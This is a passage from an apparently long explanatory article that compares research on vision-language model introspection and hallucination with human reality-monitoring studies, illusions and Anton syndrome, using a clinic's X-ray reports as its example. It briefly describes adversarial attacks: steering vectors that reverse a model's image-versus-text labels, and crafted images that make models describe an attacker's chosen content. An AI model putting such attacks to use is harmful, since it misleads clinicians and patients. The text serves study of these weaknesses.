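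The team also repeated Lindsey's test of inserting words into the model's response. When the inserted word was a wrong object name, Gemma-3-27B denied having meant it in 99% of cases. Injecting the matching concept beforehand led it to accept the name in at most 1.3% of cases, whereas this kind of injection made Claude more likely to accept an inserted word. Gemma may have compared the name with the picture. That would be a sensible strategy, but its answers would then not show a user what it had meant to say.

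### Whether models know what they detect

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that a model can detect that something unusual has happened without any access to what it was. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. A model with partial access to the content should make related mistakes, such as "river" for "ocean", but these guesses were unrelated to the injected concept.

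They explain the correct names by the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model towards the concept while it writes. Two further results support this:

- When they stopped injecting before the answer began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been at a middle or late layer.
- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones between 15 and 43 words in, as if the push needed time to overcome the default.

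They also found that detection needs careful controls. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of responses that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so its tendency to say yes does not account for all of its detections.

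Gemma-3-27B's results only partly fit this account. The model had to name the thought in one word, with no room to drift towards the right answer, and it named the thought correctly almost ten times as often as when the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind. If the push alone produced the names, the two prompts should have given more similar results. But the injection continued while the model wrote its answer, and the "first word" prompt may have strong default answers. Stopping the injection before the answer would be a better test, which the VLM study didn't run.

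*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds to the sceptical case. According to *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), it argues that real introspection requires both privileged access to an internal state and a second process that represents that state. It also finds that models which detect injections can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. General anomaly detection would explain that result. The distinction matters in a clinic because a model's report of something odd about a nodule doesn't show whether the oddity is in the X-ray or in the model's own processing.

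#### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that models detect more than they report. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier parts of a conversation to avoid recomputing them. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it computed these results for a first exchange whose wording they had fixed. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. Because of this setup, the model couldn't infer the concept from its own earlier words, and the injection was no longer altering its activations while it replied.

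With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this form of the question.

To see what happened inside the model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took its last step, which turns a vector into a score for each word, and applied it to the vectors of earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their models when the final answer was "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B, the model that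 did best in the VLM study. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised that model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to decline certain requests may therefore also teach it to deny having unusual internal states.

The middle layers also contained information about the content. When the model was asked to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, its late layers conveyed up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept it was. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, so 1.66 bits is roughly equivalent to narrowing the list to three. This is an average, and accuracy varied widely by concept. The model identified "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

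These results don't refute the content-agnostic account. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist in the activations, where a researcher can read them, without the model recognising them as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation. Their controls also leave some doubt about detection. Injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The helpful document also cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

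Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoid the problem of naming an injected concept by asking the model where it was injected. They inject the concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model must give the position or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own earlier output as a clue. Gemma-3-12B found the right position in 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. It also named a position in about 12% of trials without an injection, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37%. The success rates are for favourable cases, because the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best.

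Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small sets of attention heads. One set, in the middle layers, affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Switching off the first set's response suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the location. This shows how a model can have correct information about its own state and still answer "none". They also reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection, because they think detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change through an internal route and does more than put it straight into words.

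Evidence from both camps shows that a model's denial is only a weak sign that nothing was wrong. Someone who can read the model's activations may do better to probe them than to ask the model.

### Telling the picture from the text beside it

Confusion can also arise between two real inputs. If a clinic sends an X-ray with a referral note that mentions a nodule, the model may report the nodule from the note. Hua and colleagues tested whether VLMs keep such sources apart by pairing photographs with captions that described something else, and asking for the content of one or the other. They scored 11 open models by selectivity:

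selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source

The score counts only answers that clearly named one of the two sources, seen or imagined. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no preference, and −1 means the model always reports the wrong source. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to 1. Only InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. Many small models did poorly, and models whose software puts markers around the image did better than models without them.

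In further tests, when the markers around the image and the caption were removed or swapped, three of the best models still reported image content accurately, but their accuracy on captions fell to about chance. Image tokens are so unlike word tokens that a simple classifier separates them perfectly, whereas only its label distinguishes a caption from the other text in the prompt. The choice of label also mattered, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B could find the "text" without a marker but largely failed to find the "document". A clinic that sends several notes with an X-ray should therefore label each one clearly and use the same labels when it asks about them.

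The markers also spread the source label into the representations of the caption tokens that follow them. When the researchers deleted the markers but kept the caption's activations from a run that had included them, selectivity for captions recovered to around 0.6 in two of the models. An attacker with access to the activations could reverse the label. Vectors that Hua and colleagues trained to do this drove Qwen2.5-VL-32B's selectivity close to −1.

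Good VLMs can tell what a picture shows from what a text says, at least when the two have nothing in common. Hua and colleagues chose captions that clearly didn't match their photographs, but a referral note describes things that the X-ray might well show, which probably makes the sources harder to separate. They also named a source and asked the model for its content, whereas someone reading an X-ray report needs to know which source a given finding came from.

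### The model's own earlier words

A model's earlier answers can also lead it to report something that isn't in the input. If it invents a pacemaker in its first reply, that reply becomes part of the text it processes for every later one. If the user asks three questions later whether the patient has a pacemaker, the model may say yes based only on its first mistake.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a laboratory test used on people to this problem. The model works through pairs of words in which either the experimenter supplies the second word or the model generates it. Later, the model must identify the source of each second word. The experimenter knows the answers without examining the model's activations, so the test also works on models available only through a company's interface.

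The study tests six language models with the same materials as an earlier experiment with people. In one experiment, each trial takes place within a single message or over several turns. In the other, the model completes a block of 20 or 40 pairs, with or without corrections along the way, before any questions about their source. This second experiment is closer to a long consultation, in which the question about the pacemaker comes well after the word first appeared. Researchers could adapt the study for VLMs by replacing the supplied words with objects in pictures and later asking the model which objects it had seen and which it had only suggested.

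### What a self-report is worth

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about a clinic's X-rays, 100 of them invented, and the clinic asks it whether it saw or imagined each one. If it flagged invented statements as often as Gemma-3-27B gave correct thought reports with an object in view, it would flag about three of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of three in 972, it would also flag about three of the 900 genuine statements. About half of its warnings would be right, compared with the 10% of all statements that are invented. But the 994 statements it said were based on what it saw would still include 97 invented ones, or 9.8%. If it flagged invented statements at the higher rate measured with grey pictures, 34.7%, that share would fall to 6.8%. These rates come from injected concepts, so the calculation only illustrates how a rare warning can be informative even when the model's usual answer,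 that it saw something, is very weak evidence that it did.

A clinic can measure the real rates without injecting anything. It can use the replacement test from the previous section to sort statements into grounded and ungrounded, ask the model whether it saw each finding, and score the replies as it would any detector's output. The clinic has to word the question the same way in the test and in daily use, because Gemma-3-27B's reports depended heavily on the wording.

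## How human errors of perception compare

People also sometimes misjudge whether something came from their eyes or from their own minds. Psychologists have studied these mistakes for more than a century. They control what is on the screen, so they can compare a person's report with what was shown, as an experimenter can after injecting a concept into a model. Their results help in judging the common claim that models "hallucinate" much as people do. Similar mistakes can have different causes, so a check that catches a mistake with one cause may miss a similar mistake with another.

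### Working out where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out an influential account of reality monitoring in 1981. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Gershman (2019) uses "reality monitoring" for judging whether a memory came from perception or imagination, and "reality testing" for making the same judgement about a present experience. Later researchers often use "reality monitoring" for both.

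On this account, people have to infer where a memory came from, because it has no label giving its source. Memories of real events tend to contain more colour, sound and detail about the place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People weigh these cues, usually without noticing, and can also check a memory against outside evidence such as a train ticket. They make mistakes when the memory of an imagined event has the cues of a real one. For example, people who imagine words in a particular speaker's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard that speaker say them.

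Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested 45 people with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants either received both words or supplied the second one themselves, and later said whether they had perceived it, imagined it or not met it before. They judged the source less accurately when the pairs came through headphones than when they appeared on a screen, probably because participants were putting the words into inner speech, which resembles a heard word more than a printed one. They were also less accurate if they had said the pair silently instead of aloud. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

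A VLM starts with an advantage over human memory because its image tokens differ from its word tokens, and that difference marks where the input came from. But the model doesn't reliably keep this source information for a particular finding when it produces an answer, so its report about where "nodule" came from can be wrong, as a person's can.

### Real pictures taken for imagination

In 1910, Cheves Perky asked people to look at a point on a screen and picture an object there, such as a tomato, a banana or a leaf. Without telling them, she projected a patch of the right colour and shape onto the screen from behind, just bright enough to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, none of them realised they were looking at anything real, except on a couple of occasions when someone mishandled the projector.

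The projections still affected what participants reported. Some were surprised to imagine an upright banana when they had tried for a horizontal one, and another tried for a maple leaf but got an elm. They also reported details that the blurred patches didn't contain, such as a readable title on a book. The invented title resembles a VLM's hallucination because it adds a detail to something real. The main error is the reverse of a hallucination, since Perky's participants attributed a real input to their own minds. Some VLMs also do this. For example, InternVL3.5-8B reported an injected thought for every picture of an object, although nobody had injected one.

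The effect was fragile. Onlookers who weren't trying to imagine anything saw the patches clearly. When the psychologist Sydney Segal first tried to repeat the experiment, her participants also noticed the patches, and she got the effect only after she had people relax. She then projected pictures that didn't match what people were imagining. When she projected a tomato while people imagined the New York skyline, several reported seeing New York at sunset. Segal concluded that imagining something interferes with seeing, so a picture has to be brighter before people notice it. On her reading, the experiment doesn't show that a mental image and a faint picture are inherently indistinguishable.

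### A threshold for "real"

Once participants know that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them, so repeating the test on the same person spoils it. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore tested hundreds of people online, with only one critical trial each. Participants imagined a grating, a patch of tilted stripes, while looking at moving noise, and rated how vivid the imagined grating was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a faint real grating gradually appeared in the noise, with either the tilt they were imagining or the perpendicular one. They then had to say whether a real grating had been on the screen.

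The study compared three ways in which the brain might compute the strength on which people base this judgement:

- Separate signals: strength = real signal
- Suppression, as in the Perky effect: strength = real signal − imagined signal
- Mixing: strength = real signal + imagined signal

In each case, a person judges the grating to be real if the strength exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 2.5. A real grating adds 1 on average, and the average person's imagery also has a strength of 2.5. The next table works through the mixing model, leaving out random variation:

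| Imagined | On the screen | Strength | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left tilt, at 2.0 | Left tilt | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | Real (correct) |
| Left tilt, at 2.0 | Only noise | 2.0 | Imagined (correct) |
| Left tilt, at 2.0 | Right tilt | 2.0 for left, 1.0 for right | Imagined (a miss) |
| Left tilt, at 2.8 | Only noise | 2.8 | Real (wrong) |

In the first row, two-thirds of the strength of the correct answer comes from imagination, and the grating alone would not have crossed the threshold. The answer is still grounded, because it would change if the grating disappeared. A VLM can correctly report a nodule in much the same way, when a faint trace in the X-ray adds to a strong expectation.

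In the full model, each signal varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41. A person with imagery of 2.0 would then call the matching grating real about 64% of the time and a purely imagined one real about 36% of the time.

The results favoured mixing. Among the 272 people in the main analysis, 41% judged the grating to be real when it matched what they were imagining and 25% when it didn't. Separate signals would have produced no difference, and suppression would have produced the opposite one. People who judged the matching grating to be real also rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't (3.12 compared with 2.16). They might have been rating the real grating by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people and no grating at all. Those who wrongly reported one again gave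 higher vividness ratings (2.80 compared with 2.29).

The model predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. If the threshold equals average imagery strength, about half of people should mistake an imagined grating for a real one. In the second experiment, 40 of the 339 participants (about 12%) did.

The 25% figure also needs care because it leaves out people in the mismatched condition who took the grating they were imagining for a real one. The researchers excluded 36 people for reporting a grating with the wrong tilt, which in that condition was the tilt they had been imagining.

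Another result is hard to explain with a fixed threshold. People who wrongly dismissed the matching grating as imaginary had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than people who correctly judged it to be real. With a fixed threshold, stronger imagery should have made them more likely to call the grating real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold varies between people and situations, and that people with vivid imagery find it harder to set one that separates real from imagined. In 1910, few people would have expected a hidden projector, so Perky's participants may have demanded much stronger evidence before calling a picture real.

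The closest parallel in a vision-language model comes from Gemma-3-27B, which more often listed an injected concept as something it had seen when the injection was stronger. The wording of the question and the location of the injection also mattered.

### Whether confidence gives the error away

People who know that imagining stripes makes them see stripes should be less confident when they report seeing them. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested this on 102 people and then on another 111. Participants looked for a grating (a pattern of stripes) in noise while imagining the same grating, imagining a perpendicular one or imagining nothing. They rated their confidence after each answer.

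The study measured the tendency to say "yes" with a standard statistic, the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a cumulative normal distribution reaches that rate. A lower c means a person says "yes" more readily, whether or not there is a grating. In the first experiment, imagining the matching grating lowered the average c from 0.22 to 0.01. For someone about as good at detecting gratings as these participants, that would raise the false-alarm rate from about 7% to 10% and the hit rate from about 85% to 89%. Imagining the perpendicular grating did not significantly change c.

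People's confidence ratings didn't reveal the error. In the second experiment, people were slightly more confident when they reported a grating that matched their imagery, whereas awareness of the error would have made them less confident. The first experiment showed no clear change. In a model fitted to the ratings, the boundary between high and low confidence was the same distance from the yes/no boundary with and without imagery, so imagery shifted people's confidence along with their yes/no answers. These estimates are uncertain enough to allow for a little awareness of the error, but not for the full correction that an informed person would make.

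The same people did show insight when the researchers asked a general question at the end. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no effect, they rated the influence of matching imagery at 68, so on average they knew it made them more likely to report a grating. The size of the effect they reported was not significantly related to how far their own criterion had moved or to their confidence on individual trials.

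This resembles a VLM that answers yes when asked whether it can invent details but doesn't mark the invented pacemaker in its report. In both cases the general admission is accurate but doesn't identify the error. Asking a tired radiologist "how sure are you?" could also fail to reveal an error if an expectation has made a faint shadow look stronger, although nobody has shown that results with striped patches apply to X-rays.

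### What recordings from the brain add

Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes a 2025 brain-scanning study, led by Nadine Dijkstra, that looked directly for the mixed signal. Participants imagined stripes sloping one way while looking at a screen of static, and reported whether real stripes were there. They reported seeing stripes more often when they were looking for the pattern they were imagining, even if the screen showed none.

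Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples that responds to both seen and imagined objects, predicted whether people would judge a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal" and propose that another region, the anterior insula, compares it with a threshold to produce the yes-or-no decision. The commentary *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) similarly describes signals in the fusiform gyrus that higher regions monitor.

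Brain scans of this kind record activity without changing it, so they can't show that the signal causes the judgement. Dijkstra plans to test this by stimulating the fusiform gyrus, though she says doing so is technically very difficult. Researchers who study VLMs can already do the equivalent experiment by injecting concepts, so the causal evidence is better for models than for people.

Electrodes inside the brain show its activity in finer detail than scans. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, Wadia and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients who already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures used an axis code, in which a neuron's firing varies with an object's position along one direction in a space of visual features. When the patients then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects, about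 40% of the object-tuned neurons became active again and followed a similar code.

The threshold model could hold even if individual neurons fire as strongly for imagined objects as for seen ones. In Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), Wadia says that these neurons reactivated "with roughly equal strength", but imagination may reactivate fewer of them. If seeing a cup makes 100 neurons fire ten times each, the total is 1,000. If imagining it makes 40 of them fire ten times each, the total is 400. A region that adds up this activity would receive a weaker signal from imagination, although nobody has shown that the brain does this.

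Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that the true overlap is probably larger than 40%, because noise in the recordings hides some of it. They also note that a decoder could distinguish seen objects from imagined ones using only a few of these neurons, and that it isn't clear what the decoder relied on. Like a probe on a VLM, the decoder shows that the neurons carry the information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it.

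### Why the problem exists at all

A brain with separate systems for seeing and imagining would never confuse the two, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why it would be wasteful. To work out whether a couch will fit through your front door, you can rotate it in your imagination because you have learned how solid objects look and move as you turn them. A separate imagination system would need its own copy of all that knowledge. Copying only the image of the couch wouldn't help, because the image doesn't show how the couch would look as it turned.

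Using the perceptual system for both perceiving and imagining solves this, but the brain then has to tell which it is doing. The paper considers two possible clues, sensory detail and deliberate control, and neither is reliable. People often imagine a couch without its colour, but they can imagine the colour too, and sometimes need to, for example to decide whether a new food looks like the one that made them ill. People usually choose what to imagine, but images also come to mind uninvited, and people exert a similar control over real perception when they pay attention. The paper therefore concludes that the brain must weigh several clues flexibly.

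Gershman offers a more speculative version, borrowed from a way of training image generators. One part of the brain produces simulated input and another, the discriminator, tries to tell it from the real thing. If seeing and imagining are equally common, an ideal discriminator would judge a pattern of activity as follows:

chance that it is real = p(pattern when seeing) ÷ [p(pattern when seeing) + p(pattern when imagining)]

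Suppose seeing and imagining are equally likely. If a pattern occurs in 8% of cases of seeing and 2% of cases of imagining, there is an 80% chance that it is real. If it occurs in 5% of each, the chance is 50% and the pattern provides no evidence. The same logic limits detectors of synthetic X-rays. If imagination were perfect, people could not tell it from sight by content alone, so they may avoid confusing the two because ordinary mental imagery is weak.

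VLMs have a related problem because the same parameters process content from the image and content from other sources, and the model needs its knowledge of ordinary chest scans to read an unusual one. But a developer can delete the image tokens and run the same question again to test whether the answer depended on the image. This is a cleaner test than any a person can perform on their own perception, because someone who closes their eyes still remembers what they saw.

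### Images crafted to mislead people

Adversarial images originally seemed to show a sharp difference between people and machines, because people still saw a school bus in an altered image that a network classified as an ostrich. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images could affect people under conditions that favoured an effect. They made changes that worked on many vision models at once, and adapted the models to imitate the first stages of human vision. Then they showed people the images for a fraction of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

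The changes pushed people's choices in the same direction as the models'. As a control, the researchers applied the pattern upside down, so that it added about as much clutter but no longer lined up with the picture. This disrupted people's choices less, so clutter alone doesn't explain the effect. The finding applies to people who see the picture only briefly.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They might, for example, alter one copy of a photograph of a vase towards "cat" and another towards "truck", then show people both and ask which looks more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel's brightness had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The preference was slight, and it doesn't mean that anyone mistook the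 vase for a cat, because a forced choice can reveal an influence too weak to change what people would say the picture shows.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled neural networks, some of which look like television static or abstract patterns, and asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen. Across eight experiments, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. This measures how well people can anticipate a machine's mistake, which they may do without making it themselves. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran their own experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the images and on the alternative labels.

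The image changes that affected people most came from networks trained to resist attacks. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to compute image changes of limited size. Those from the ordinary networks hardly affected which object people reported, while changes of the same size from the adversarially trained networks often altered it and could push people towards a category the researchers had chosen in advance.

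Together, these experiments show that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns in images, but not that people share the networks' extreme vulnerability. The recent attack by Jia's group usually made commercial models describe something close to the attacker's target, while changes computed on ordinary networks had no comparable effect on people. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since adversarial training should make a network rely less on the faint patterns that people never notice.

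At present, a radiologist who looks at an adversarially altered X-ray will often read it correctly, because the change affects the model far more than the person. If developers make encoders more robust, attackers may have to use changes that also mislead people. Attacks would become harder, but when one succeeded, a radiologist checking the model's work would be more likely to make the same mistake.

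### Illusions, and illusions that aren't there

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal. Gershman summarises a common explanation, which is that people perceive their best inference about the world rather than the raw input. An inference that usually works fails on an unusual drawing.

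A VLM can appear to do better than people when it correctly answers that the lines in a famous illusion are equal. But articles about the illusion nearly always say this, and the model may be repeating them. Ullman (2024) tested for this in *The Illusion-Illusion* with pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain none, such as lines that really are crooked, or an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit drawing. Many of the models still described them as illusions.

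People and models therefore fail on different pictures. A person misjudges the original illusion but easily sees when the lines in an altered copy are obviously unequal. A model that has recognised the famous picture may answer correctly about the original and wrongly about the copy. The person's error comes from how the visual system handles the drawing, while the model's seems to come from what people have written about it. A person who recognises the picture too quickly can also make the model's mistake, but a second look usually corrects it.

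The models that kept counting two legs on three-legged birds made much the same mistake. To test whether a model has looked at an illusion, a tester should change the drawing so that the usual answer is false.

### Denied blindness and recognised visions

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, but people don't notice a hole there. Gershman contrasts this with the wallpaper behind your head, which you may be certain is there without seeming to see it. Seeming to see something is therefore different from being confident that it exists. A VLM's answer doesn't preserve this distinction.

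Anton syndrome involves a far larger gap between what people see and what they report, and of all the human errors it most resembles a mirage. It usually follows damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, often from strokes. Patients can't see but insist that they can, and when a doctor asks what is in the room, they may describe clothes, faces or furniture that aren't there. They also walk into things and blame poor light or missing glasses.

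The condition is rare, so evidence about its cause comes largely from individual cases. One proposal is that the brain's speech areas receive no signal that the visual areas have failed, and fill the gap with something plausible. Another is that patients mistake their own mental images for sight. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995) argued for this second explanation in *Imagery without perception*, which described a blind patient who denied the blindness but could still form visual images. Patients paralysed on one side provide indirect support for a monitoring failure. Garrison and colleagues cite evidence that those who deny the paralysis do worse on reality-monitoring tests than those who acknowledge it.

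People with Charles Bonnet syndrome also see patterns, faces or figures that aren't there, but they don't usually believe they are real. They have lost some of their sight, typically to eye disease, and the usual explanation is that visual areas of the brain become active on their own when they receive too little input. Dijkstra and colleagues cite the syndrome, along with lucid dreaming, as a case in which an experience seems real but the person generally knows that it isn't.

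Charles Bonnet syndrome shows that producing false visual content and believing it are separate failures. The two-factor theory of delusions, which Gershman describes, makes the same division. It holds that a delusion requires both abnormal content and a fault in the process that evaluates it, and that people with only the abnormal content have strange experiences without false beliefs. By analogy, Charles Bonnet patients would have only the abnormal content, and Anton patients would have both. The theory wasn't developed to explain blindness, so this isn't an established diagnosis.

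A mirage also combines invented content with a failure to flag it, but the model's information may be better than an Anton patient's. Hong and Quan's probes distinguished black pictures from real ones almost perfectly using the activations of models that still invented answers. Anton syndrome results from injury and persists whatever the doctor asks, whereas mirages occur in models that are working as trained and depend heavily on the wording of the question. A model that has just invented a description of a missing X-ray can describe the real one accurately once it is supplied.

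### What looking again adds

| Human error | What a model does that looks similar | What researchers know about the human cause | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking imagination for sight | Lists an injected concept as seen | Real and imagined signals seem to add up, and strong sums feel real | For models, wording and entry point matter as well as strength |
| Being swayed by an adversarial image | Describes the attacker's target | Some sensitivity to the same image patterns | Effects on people are usually far smaller, except with changes computed on robust networks |
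| Seeing an illusion | Reports an illusion in an ordinary drawing | Visual inference that usually works | The model's error seems to come from familiar text and pictures |
| Anton syndrome | Describes an image it never received | Damage to visual areas, and probably a failure of monitoring | The patient's error comes from injury and persists |
| Charles Bonnet syndrome | Invents a detail | Probably spontaneous activity in visual areas that lack input | Patients usually know that the vision is unreal |

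Many of the experiments above work only because they stop people from checking. Dijkstra and Fleming's participants stared at noise on a screen, and Elsayed's had only a fraction of a second to look. Outside the laboratory, a person who isn't sure about a shape in the corner can keep looking, step sideways, touch the object or ask someone else. An imagined cat or a pattern that misleads the eye from one angle is unlikely to pass all these tests. A VLM that receives one picture can't run any of them, though an application can give it a live camera, a robot arm or a second sensor.

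More input doesn't help someone who fails to use it. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, even though they can still hear and feel, and get new evidence of their blindness whenever they walk into a door. A robot that receives a new camera frame every second could have the same problem if its model treats each frame as confirmation of what it has already written. Anyone who adds a camera to such a system should test whether a contradictory frame changes the model's report.

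Humans also have less of an advantage when the evidence is a file. A radiologist who looks again at a stored X-ray sees the same pixels and can't view the nodule from another angle or touch it. The radiologists who tried to pick out synthetic X-rays had this limitation.
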